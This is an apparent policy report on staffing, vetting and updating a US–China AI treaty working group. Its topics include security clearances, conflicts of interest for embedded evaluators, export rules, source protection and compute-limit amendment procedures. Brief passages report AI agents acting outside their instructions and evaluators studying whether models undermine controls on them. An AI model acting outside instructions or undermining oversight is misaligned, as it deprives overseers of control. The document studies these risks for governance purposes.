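| Role | Number | Main work |
|---|---|---|
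| Training engineers | 2 | Write counting rules and judge whether a declared training run is plausible |
| Chip engineer | 1 | Convert different chips into a common unit and examine monitoring devices |
| Data-centre engineer | 1 | Define a group of chips and plan measurements on site |
| Evaluators | 2 | Agree on test conditions and explain why two laboratories' results differ |
| Security specialists | 2 | Design incident notices and look for ways to cheat or steal |
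| Treaty lawyer | 1 | Check each text against the agreement and domestic law |
| Interpreters | 2 | Interpret at meetings and compare the two language versions |
| Intelligence officer | 1 | Compare the other side's statements with secret evidence and advise on what to reveal |

**Training engineers.** It takes experience to know where a compute estimate made by multiplying parameters by tokens will be wrong. An engineer who has run a large training job knows how often chips fail, how much work developers repeat and which records they normally keep. Two engineers from different laboratories would be less likely than one to mistake a single company's habits for general practice.

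**Hardware engineers.** Chips and data centres need different engineers. A chip engineer can judge whether slower memory makes a processor much less useful, or whether a monitoring device could contain a hidden circuit. A data-centre engineer knows how much power and cooling a data centre needs, and whether the cables between two halls are fast enough for their chips to train one model together.

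**Evaluators and security specialists.** Evaluators know how to get the best performance out of a model, and how bad testing can make a model appear weak. One security specialist should have defended large computer networks, since incident notices have to be useful to the people who receive them. The other should be an experienced attacker, who would mainly check each draft for ways a dishonest developer could get around it.

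**The lawyer and the interpreters.** A lawyer would look for gaps in wording, like the missing words "or destruction" in the 1974 sentence about submarines. Interpreters would have a harder job than usual because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An American might use "AI safety" to mean keeping a model under control, while a Chinese colleague hears a phrase that also covers theft and hostile use. Each side needs its own interpreters so that it can check the other's translation.

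**An intelligence officer** could warn the engineers when satellite photographs or intercepted messages contradict a declaration, and could keep them from revealing a secret source by asking too specific a question. But companies and the other side would be more guarded with the officer present, so the group might do better to hold purely technical meetings without one.

Membership would depend on the agreement. If the governments wanted to turn their reported understanding on military decisions into procedures, each side would need an officer who had planned operations. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would need far more people. It would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, and inspectors would check compliance partly through interviews. The interviewers would have to be researchers themselves to tell forbidden work from ordinary work. The proposal also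 gives inspectors continuous physical access to chips at first, which would require permanent teams at the monitored data centres.

### Five ways to recruit them

Under all of the American routes, federal criminal law bars officials from working on a matter that affects their own financial interests, or those of a spouse or an organisation with which they are arranging a job. Officials can often comply by selling their shares. An engineer from an AI company may hold most of their savings in that company's shares, and a rule on training compute could considerably change the value of those shares.

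**Career staff** are the easiest to keep independent, since they have usually sold any shares that cause a conflict and have no outside employer to return to. They also remember why the group chose a particular wording, which helps when a dispute arises years later. Their main weakness is a lack of recent experience. Few government employees have trained one of the largest models, and the salary limit makes it hard to hire people who have.

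**The national laboratories** have done this kind of work before. Los Alamos developed CORRTEX, the cable system that measured nuclear tests. The laboratories also operate some of the world's largest supercomputers, so they have chip and data-centre engineers who do not work for an AI company. Contractors run most of the laboratories and must disclose business interests that could bias their advice. Some laboratories also partner with AI companies. The laboratories have more experience with scientific computing than with commercial models. Federal procurement rules allow only officials to conduct foreign relations, so laboratory staff could advise the American side but not speak for it.

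**Temporary appointments** can bring in people who would not accept a government career. Universities, national laboratories and many non-profits can lend staff to the government for up to four years under a programme that is closed to companies. Another arrangement lets experts keep an outside job if they serve no more than 130 days a year, although they must avoid matters that affect their employer. The 130-day limit would be tight for a busy commission. The SCC's first three sessions took about 24 weeks, or 120 working days, in little more than a year. An adviser who attended all of them would have had about ten days left for preparation at home.

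People on temporary appointments may also think about their next job while they draft. For one year after they leave, US law bars officials who negotiated a treaty from using inside knowledge to advise anyone on the continuing talks. But the law covers only treaties that need the Senate's consent, so it would apparently not apply to working texts like the SCC's 1974 procedures, which did not need it. The government could close this gap by writing a similar restriction into each expert's contract.

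**Staff seconded from companies** would have the most current knowledge but also the most serious conflicts of interest. If an engineer's employer trained its models largely on text generated by older models, the engineer would know that leaving such text out of the count would help the company, and might also honestly believe that this was the simpler rule. Companies would also hesitate to show their training records to a competitor's employee.

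This is hard to solve by regulation, as a Defense Department programme shows. Companies can lend the department staff and keep paying them, but the borrowed employees are barred from seeing trade secrets that would be valuable to their own firm. A training engineer who could not look at other companies' training records would be little help in checking a count. Company engineers could instead answer the group's questions as witnesses and test a draft on their own records, while others write the text.

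**Outside evaluators** work for non-profits and specialist firms that test models for the developers. They know several companies' models, and most do not sell competing ones. But they depend on the developers for access and sometimes for money.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models without seeing much of how companies built them. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Both companies were under pressure after their AI agents acted outside their instructions.

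Anthropic started with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to them as colleagues. The company cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic builds its models.

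The arrangements at OpenAI are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff examine OpenAI's own tests, and states that their access is not comparable to an employee's. METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, also have agreements with OpenAI.

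In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Informal contact with employees matters because they can point out what a visitor has missed. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

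The companies have begun to write conflict-of-interest rules. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for cool-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, only computing power, equipment and desks. But OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and can reject them over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest.

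Other cases show how hard it is to keep evaluators separate from the companies they evaluate. Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. For each, that averages $200 million a year, 20 times CAISSI's budget. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, and that Anthropic thinks the money should come from governments or a shared fund. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like ordinary contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of its findings.

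SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that even METR is too small and too close to Anthropic's staff to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such close ties to a client might have to refuse to audit it. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but bank examiners have legal authority.

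METR's first results partly answer this criticism. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to NPR, the report increased concern about AI systems building their successors, so METR was evidently willing to publish findings that could embarrass its host. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR disclosed the removal and could still state its main conclusions about risk.

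The embedded teams are evidence that outsiders can work on a company's most sensitive systems and understand them well enough to form their own judgement. A commission could draw on these teams for the evaluators on the roster and perhaps a security specialist. But there are few people to choose from. METR already works with both companies, and two of the largest teams have only six people each. A government that hired four or five of them would weaken the evaluations it might later need.

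They would also still be bound by their confidentiality duties. Apollo's staff may not publish what they learn in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently. An evaluator who moved from such a team to the American side of a commission might know that a draft rule had a loophole but be unable to explain it. To get that explanation, the government would need the company's permission or a law that overrides the contract. The government should also pay the evaluators itself and choose them without a company's approval, since neither Beijing nor rival American companies would trust a delegation that one developer had helped to select.

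### Can unequal sides work as equals?

American and Chinese experts would start with different knowledge of each other's models. DeepSeek and Z.ai publish the weights of important models, so CAISI can run them on its own computers. The leading American companies keep the weights of their strongest models private, so Chinese experts can at best test them as customers. The natural unit for comparing chips is an Nvidia product that American engineers designed.

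The two SCC teams were unequal in other ways. The Soviet team was smaller and less free to improvise, but it knew the inside of Soviet silos and submarines, which the Americans could only photograph from above. Both governments had to accept each text, which also protected whichever side understood less, because it could take the draft home for other specialists to read, as both sides did in the winter of 1973–74.

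That protection takes time, and it works only if someone at home can find the problem. Suppose an American draft doesn't count the compute used to generate training text. For a model that used 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in training and another 10<sup>25</sup> to generate half of its training text, the omission lowers the total by a seventh. A Chinese expert who sees this can ask for something in return, but one who only suspects a trick will probably reject the whole draft, and the Americans will think China is stalling.

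The group could reduce this risk by testing each rule on an invented case before anyone signs it. Both sides would receive the same description of a training run, including its chips, dates, number formats and data, and separately calculate the total. If they got different answers, either the wording was unclear or one side had misunderstood it. New START's sample recordings served a similar purpose for playback machines. The less experienced side would learn from every example, and neither side would have to reveal a real model.

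Each government also knows less than its own companies about their AI work. If Washington's experts cannot check an American developer's records, they can only pass its figures on to Beijing unverified. The Soviet and American components never had to rely on a private firm this way when they reported how many launchers their crews had dismantled. Beijing can more easily order its companies to open their records, but its experts would still need the skill to notice if something was missing.

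## How could its members be cleared, and what could they disclose?

Members of an AI working group would need security clearances, because preparing for a meeting would require access to some of their own government's secrets, such as intelligence about the other side's data centres. At the meeting, they would have to avoid revealing those secrets or anything valuable they had learned at an AI company. Even a cleared expert can reveal a secret by accident, sometimes just by asking a question.

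### What a clearance opens

The United States classifies information as Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Officials usually keep information about intelligence sources in separate compartments, and even someone with a Top Secret clearance needs further approval to see it. People may also see only what their job requires. The Energy Department has its own clearances for nuclear weapon secrets, so some national laboratory staff hold those instead.

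An AI delegation's instructions would probably be secret, because they would show where Washington was willing to give way. Intelligence about Chinese chips and any software flaws that American agencies had not disclosed would probably be secret too. But whatever an expert tells Chinese colleagues is no longer secret from China, so clearances matter mainly for preparation at home. Some of that preparation, such as writing a rule for counting operations, requires no secret information.

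### Eight months for a Top Secret clearance

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, gives average clearance times for employees of defence contractors. These times are the best available guide for people from private companies.

| Phase | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
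| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

If the US government had nominated an engineer for a Top Secret clearance on the day of the September summit, the engineer could have expected to receive it in late May 2027. That is months after the two governments' first exchange, which they had promised for November 2026.

The government's Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, reports a lower figure in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The average for high-risk positions, the category that includes Top Secret, was 148 days in early 2026, against a target of 75. That average excludes the slowest tenth of cases.

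Those slow cases make a large difference. Between April and June 2026, the fastest 90 per cent of high-risk investigations took 67 days on average, while the average for all of them was 82. The slowest tenth must therefore have averaged about 217 days:

(82 − 0.9 × 67) / 0.1 = 217

Investigators take longer to check relatives, jobs and addresses abroad, so many AI researchers would probably fall into that slowest tenth.

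GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance grew between the 2022 and 2025 fiscal years. The Council's figure then fell from 220 days in mid-2025 to 148. These trends are uncertain, because GAO also cites a 2023 review that found several intelligence organisations had not recorded their processing times accurately.

In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), an official said the agency wanted AI to make "little tiny decisions" and pass the results to a person. This could speed up investigations, but for contractors' employees, the longest phase now comes after the investigation, when officials decide whether to trust the applicant.

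### Foreign ties and limits on publishing

Only US citizens can normally hold a clearance, and many leading AI researchers in the United States came from abroad. The research group MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, one of the main AI conferences. Of the top researchers at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Some of those from abroad have since become American citizens, so these figures do not show how many are ineligible. The engineers who train companies' largest models may also have a different mix of backgrounds, because the study covered only people who publish papers.

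Dual nationality does not automatically disqualify an American from a security clearance. Under guidelines from 2017, officials consider whether applicants have put another country's interests first or concealed a tie to it, and whether a foreign government could pressure them through their relatives. An engineer with parents in Shanghai might get a clearance for other work, but negotiating with China would be the hardest job to approve, because Beijing could threaten the parents to influence the talks. If the engineer were refused, the delegation could lose someone who speaks Chinese and knows the Chinese laboratories well.

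In a Quincy Institute brief, Simon (2026) argues that excluding researchers by nationality harms the United States by shrinking its research and pushing talented people elsewhere. Simon would apply tighter controls only in clearly defined sensitive areas. Intelligence briefings are a sensitive area, but most of the group's drafting is not, so foreign-born specialists could do much of the work without a clearance.

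Some eligible researchers would not want a clearance. People with access to intelligence compartments must agree to submit their writing on related subjects for official review before publishing it, for the rest of their lives. They must also report private foreign travel and close contacts with foreigners, which for an AI researcher may include contacts with co-authors and former students.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, may soon extend such limits to AI companies. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the agency was considering requiring clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive code-breaking work, and that it wanted to see significant findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request. The requirement would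 give a commission more cleared company researchers to choose from, but it would also confirm the researchers' fear that a clearance brings control over what they publish.

AI companies have also begun to hire people who probably held clearances in their previous jobs. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. These hires could fill the security posts in a working group, but they are unlikely to have trained a large model.

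### Permission to leave China

Under China's state secrets law, agencies vet people before giving them access to secrets and sort them into three classes by how much they will see. These people need permission to go abroad, and the restrictions can continue after they leave the job. Beijing has not published how it would vet an AI delegation.

Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that China recently extended its travel controls to people doing advanced AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, who now need official approval for foreign trips. The Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* reports that by the end of September the controls also covered their spouses and children, and applied even to short private trips.

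Beijing could easily approve travel for delegates it had chosen. Travel controls would do more harm before the talks, because Chinese and American specialists would have fewer chances to meet at conferences and learn whose judgement to trust.

They could also make Chinese engineers more cautious in meetings. Since 15 September 2026, China has been able to ban citizens from leaving if they violate its rules on technology exports, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). An analyst in that report calls the government's remit wide and its terms vague. An engineer unsure what is permitted would be wise to read out a prepared text and say nothing more, much as Everard describes Soviet advisers doing. Beijing could reduce this fear by giving each engineer a written list of permitted subjects.

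American experts might be equally nervous about sessions in China. According to the same report, Chinese authorities detained Min Zin, a political analyst and US citizen, in Yunnan in June. Washington calls the detention improper, while Beijing says he was suspected of breaking Chinese law. The governments could meet in Geneva, as the SCC did, or give every adviser diplomatic immunity.

### Three ways to start sooner

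**Interim approval.** Agencies can let people start work after a few early checks. For high-risk positions, this preliminary decision took 24 days on average between April and June 2026. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 per cent of people can start this way, though only about half of the agencies supplied data. However, this approval does not give them access to classified information. An interim clearance can, but it usually does not cover intelligence compartments, and officials are less likely to grant one if the application raises questions about foreign ties. Interim clearances would therefore help least with the specialists who face the longest waits.

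Perhaps six of the twelve people on the roster suggested earlier would need clearances: the intelligence officer, the lawyer, both interpreters, one training engineer and one security specialist. The first four would normally come from agencies where they already held clearances, so Washington might have to clear only the engineer and the security specialist. The other specialists would answer written technical questions and attend unclassified meetings.

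This arrangement helps protect secret sources, because an engineer who has never heard of a source cannot expose it. But the engineer might unknowingly raise a subject close to the secret, and the intelligence officer could not explain why it was dangerous. Uncleared experts also would not see their government's full instructions, so they might spend days refining a proposal that Washington had already decided to drop.

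**Unclassified test problems** need no clearances, so both sides could start on the invented training runs and public-model tests suggested earlier as soon as they had chosen their experts. They could not settle a real compliance dispute this way, because the evidence would probably be secret.

The best plan is probably to combine invented test problems with a cleared core. The whole group could start on the problems immediately while the government cleared the two new core members. By the time a real dispute arose, the experts would at least know the rules and each other.

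### How the SCC protected its sources

A senior intelligence officer advised the SCC's American delegation and represented the Director of Central Intelligence. Graybeal told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that the need to protect sources largely determined how the Americans raised an issue, but that he knew of no case in which it had stopped them from raising one. He gave the SA-5 radar as an example of a sensitive question that they had settled without exposing a source.

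The public transcript leaves out the details of how they did this, but Buchheim described some limits on their questions. A question had to relate to a term of an existing agreement. It should not endanger sources, deal with trivia or use more intelligence resources than the answer was worth. He said that simply asking what the Soviets were doing somewhere "would lead to madness". The link to a treaty term probably also helped to hide sources, since a commissioner could ask whether an activity complied with a particular article without explaining how Washington had noticed it.

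The Americans also avoided reacting too quickly to Soviet figures. Before each session, intelligence analysts estimated what the Soviets would report about dismantling. In 1975 they expected the Soviets to report six submarine launchers above the limit of 740, but the Soviets reported 23. The analysts checked and found the Soviet figure was correct. If the commissioner had disputed it immediately, he would have shown the Soviets that American intelligence had missed 17 launchers.

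Graybeal expected telemetry to be harder. SALT II, the 1979 treaty then before the Senate, let each side encrypt its missile test signals unless doing so impeded verification. To complain about a particular signal, the Americans would have to say they needed it, and the Soviets could conclude that the Americans had been able to read it. The Soviets might then ask which channels mattered and why. Graybeal called this a "slippery slope", because each answer would reveal a little more.

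He believed that one of the best deterrents to cheating was Soviet uncertainty about what the Americans could see. By answering carelessly, the Americans could therefore lose a source and show the Soviets which violations they could hide. If American security was at stake, he said, the government could still "lay the pictures on the table", as it had in the Cuban missile crisis.

### What an AI expert could give away

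| Secret | Could it leak in conversation? | What the group could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hardly, because 500 billion parameters fill about a terabyte | A digital fingerprint of the file |
| Training methods | Yes, sometimes in one sentence | Total compute, without the method |
| Chip designs | Partly, because specifications are easier to describe than circuits | Times on an agreed test program |
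| Software flaws | Yes, often in one sentence | The effects of an attack, with the method withheld until the flaw is repaired |

Model weights are the most valuable item in the table, but nobody would need to bring them to a meeting. The experts would have to be more careful when discussing where companies store the weights and who can access them, since those details would help a thief.

Training methods are most like telemetry, because just asking about them can reveal something. Suppose an American company has secretly found a way to train good models with 4-bit numbers, which are very short and imprecise. If an American engineer asks for a special rule on 4-bit training, Chinese colleagues will suspect that it works. It would be safer to propose one rule for "any number format". The Americans had a similar reason in SALT for banning "deliberate concealment measures" without listing the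 signals they needed.

An attacker can use a software flaw until someone repairs it, so experts should tell the software's maker about the flaw before they explain it to the other government. But if an AI model is still breaking into computers, the short first notice could describe the signs of an attack and leave the method for later.

### When a conversation is an export

American export rules cover information as well as goods. If an engineer explains to a Chinese colleague how to design a controlled AI chip, the law treats the explanation as an export of technology, and the engineer may need a licence from the Commerce Department. This applies even if both are in Washington, a case lawyers call a "deemed export". Published information is generally exempt, as are the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish.

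The rules can also cover AI models. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) discuss a Commerce Department notice of 12 June 2026 that required a licence to release Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even inside the United States. They argue that American laboratories can protect national security and still recruit abroad by vetting individuals according to risk.

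Unlike the clearance system, these rules treat permanent residents of the United States like citizens, so a Chinese engineer with a green card, who normally can't hold a clearance, may still hear about controlled chip technology. A colleague on a temporary work visa may need a licence to hear what the rest of the American team is discussing.

Much of the group's work would need no licence, because the usual methods of counting training compute are public. For anything else, the delegation should obtain a written licence before the session. A useful licence would name who may receive the information, which subjects the experts may discuss and in how much detail. The lawyer on the American team could then stop a conversation that went beyond those limits.

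Washington could also write a standing exemption for an AI commission, like the one the Commerce Department's rules already include for the international inspectors who check nuclear materials and chemical weapons. The delegation would not have to apply for a licence before every meeting, but the department would still have to decide which subjects the exemption covered.

An export licence does not cover every kind of secret. If the information is classified, the agency responsible for it must also approve its release. If it belongs to a company, the expert normally needs the company's permission as well. The Chinese delegation would need approvals under China's own rules. Before sending experts to Geneva for two weeks, the two governments could therefore exchange lists of the subjects their experts were free to discuss and check how much the lists overlapped.

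### A doubtful declaration

Suppose a future agreement limits training runs to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and China declares 40 runs for the past six months. According to the declaration, one run used 20,000 chips for 45 days, which comes to 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at the chip speeds used in the earlier examples. The declared sizes of the model and its training data give almost the same figure, so the declaration looks sound. But an employee of the developer has told American intelligence that the run lasted 90 days. If that is true, the run used 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is over the limit.

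The Americans could put their doubt in several ways:

| Question | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Why did this run continue after 14 March? | Someone who knew the schedule has talked |
| What else did this data centre do in the spring? | The Americans doubt this declaration |
| May we have the standard records for these five runs? | Very little, if they ask for five every time |

The last question works only if the two governments have agreed on it in advance. Every six months, each side could choose five of the other's declarations and ask for the same set of records, without giving a reason. If the Americans suspected a run, they would choose it and pick the other four at random. Otherwise they would pick all five at random, giving every run a one-in-eight chance of selection. Chinese security officers could not tell whether any of the choices came from a leak.

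Always questioning five runs, most of them chosen at random, would also make it harder to use false declarations to test American intelligence. A government might insert small errors to see which ones the Americans questioned, but it would learn much less from a mostly random selection. Graybeal had warned against letting the Soviets use the SCC to find out how successful American intelligence had been.

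The standard records would have to cover the weeks before and after each declared run. Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking that a declared run happened as described and checking that a known data centre did no undeclared work. In this case, the record of the declared 45 days might be accurate even though the violation took place in the next 45. Power readings could help detect such work, because 20,000 chips with their servers and cooling draw roughly 28 megawatts under heavy load.

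An uncleared training engineer could examine all five sets of records without knowing which run was under suspicion. If the engineer noticed that the chips had kept working at the same rate for another 45 days, the Americans could ask about it openly, citing the Chinese records without mentioning the employee. The cleared engineer would also check the results, in case the uncleared colleague missed the extra activity or thought it unimportant.

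The chips could have been used to answer users' questions or to train another model that the developer had declared separately, or the employee could have been wrong. A developer with an innocent explanation would have good reason to find the records that proved it, because the draft counting rule penalises missing records.

The hardest case would be a forged set of records that agreed with the declaration. The Americans could ask to repeat part of the training on a computer both sides trusted, or look for evidence from other sources. If that failed, the President would have to decide whether to reveal what the employee had said. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States could show its photographs and still take more the next day. But if the Chinese authorities identified the employee, that person could go to prison and the Americans would lose their source. They might reasonably decide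 to wait, even if that left a violation unchallenged for months.

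## How could the group keep its rules up to date?

The SCC usually met twice a year. In the autumn of 2026, Google DeepMind released four AI models in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that pace, one company would release about 15 models between two sessions held six months apart.

Most new models would not require a new rule. A good definition of a reportable incident, for example, can stay the same while the models change. A limit on training compute becomes outdated much faster, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations.

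### What a fixed limit admits after two years

Suppose two governments ban training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP because they think larger runs could produce dangerous models. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor r each year, then after t years a run at the limit L produces a model that would originally have needed:

L × r<sup>t</sup>

If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold a year, then after two years a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would allow a model that would have taken 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at signing. To keep out the same models, the governments would have to lower the limit to about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

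*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, adds that developers could train dangerous models on small, unmonitored groups of chips. Scher and colleagues expect the same problem with their limit of 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored facilities. If the compute needed for training fell threefold each year, that limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year and to fewer than two after two years. Eventually an ordinary consumer computer might be enough to train a dangerous model, and a compute limit would no longer be practical.

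Growth in the number of chips causes problems even if methods don't improve. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in which neither the United States nor China trains stronger models, but each doubles its computing power every six months by adding chips. At the start, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Two years later, it would need less than six months, which leaves the other government less time to notice and respond.

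In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs less than each side gains from the pause, but only for the first 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so these are not forecasts. The draft by Scher and colleagues schedules the first review conference after three years, which would be too late in both cases. They acknowledge that the interval may need to be shorter.

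### How fast does the requirement fall?

Researchers agree that the compute needed for a given performance is falling quickly, but their estimates differ widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) cites a 2024 estimate, based on 231 language models, that the training compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

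More recent estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability and related each model's score C to its training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods and data. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6.

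The weak point is k, which the researchers estimated from three generations of Meta's Llama models. They get a fourfold fall per year using only Llama 2 and a 20-fold fall using only Llama 3.1. Including statistical error, the range is from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

Anson Ho, the study's first author, gave a newer figure in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. His best guess is a tenfold fall each year, and he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, depends on subjective weights for different levels of ability.

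| Fall per year | Basis | What a 10<sup>25</sup> limit admits after two years | Time until the limit is ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times | 2024 estimate | 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 28 months |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 3.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 15 months |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 10<sup>27</sup> | 12 months |
| 50 times | Epoch AI, top of the interval | 2.5 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 7 months |

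The requirement might fall more slowly than these rates imply if an agreement stopped training runs from growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that much of the past improvement came from making training runs larger, because a few inventions save more compute at larger scales. In one experiment, replacing an older type of neural network with a modern one cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in a tiny run and 26 in a run thirty times larger. However, the study extrapolates from very small experiments, and Ho points out that models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute.

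Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A formula that lowered the limit by the same factor every year would not account for such a jump.

An agreement could improve the estimates by requiring developers to declare their models' training compute, which companies often keep secret. Researchers need this figure, along with each model's ability and release date, to measure the rate. The draft by Scher and colleagues also lets its technical body test models trained within the limits, to find out whether the limits need to change.

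### Four ways to change a rule without a new treaty

| Procedure | Who proposes | Who can block | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START: changes to the Protocol | Either government | Either government | No fixed period |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: changes to the lists of chemicals | Any member state | One objection forces a decision by all members | About 360 days without an objection; 600 in the case below |
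| EU AI Act: changes to the compute threshold | The European Commission | The European Parliament or the Council, which represents member governments | Three months for objections, extendable to six |
| 2025 draft AI agreement: changes to compute limits | The head of the technical body | The United States or China | Immediate in an emergency, but only for 30 days |

New START required full amendments to go through the same ratification process as the treaty itself. According to the text in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, the two sides could use the BCC to make changes to the Protocol that did "not affect substantive rights or obligations". An AI group could use a similar power to add new chips to a conversion table or replace a test program. But it could hardly use that power to lower a compute limit from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup>, because that would ban training that had been legal.

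The Chemical Weapons Convention allows quick changes even to its annex of chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. Under *Article XV*, the head of the OPCW, the treaty's organisation, has 60 days to evaluate a proposed change, and the Executive Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to make a recommendation. If the Council favours the change and no member objects within another 90 days, it takes effect 180 days after members receive notice of its approval. If any member objects, the decision goes to the next conference of all members, which can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote, so a single state can delay a change but can't veto it.

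The United States, Canada and the Netherlands used this procedure after an attacker poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with Novichok, a Soviet-developed nerve agent. They proposed adding Novichok agents to the list on 16 October 2018. OPCW's *Recommendation for a Change to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) is dated 14 January 2019, so the Council used all of its 90 days.

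Russia called the proposal politically motivated. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, it objected at first, then changed its position after the other members accepted its alternative proposal to list further chemicals. The conference approved both changes on 27 November 2019, and they took effect on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). The process took 600 days, about 240 more than it would have taken without an objection. If the compute requirement falls tenfold a year, an AI limit would become 44 times too high over those 600 days.

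The Convention also provides for a scientific advisory board and lets the head of the OPCW set up temporary groups of experts on particular questions. These groups can only make recommendations. Their members serve as independent specialists, whereas the SCC's advisers spoke for their governments. An AI commission could set up a temporary group for a narrow problem, such as how to count generated training text, and dissolve it after it reports.

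**The EU's AI Act** of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The European Commission can change that threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware, after consulting experts from the member states. Either Parliament or the Council can block the change. The law is recent, so there is little evidence yet of how well this procedure works.

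A panel of independent scientists advises the EU's AI Office and can warn it about a particular model. The European Commission can then apply the extra duties to that model even if its training compute was below the threshold. If efficiency suddenly jumps, officials can therefore respond to an unexpectedly capable model before they have worked out a new threshold. A US–China group could do the same with a joint list of named models, though each government might resist listing its own.

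The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues has the fastest procedure. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General of the technical body can change a compute limit immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either founding member can veto it. The draft does not say that the Director-General can only tighten limits, or whether he or she could issue a nearly identical change on day 31. The governments would probably want to settle both points. A developer in the middle of a 90-day training run could also pause for the 30 days and then continue.

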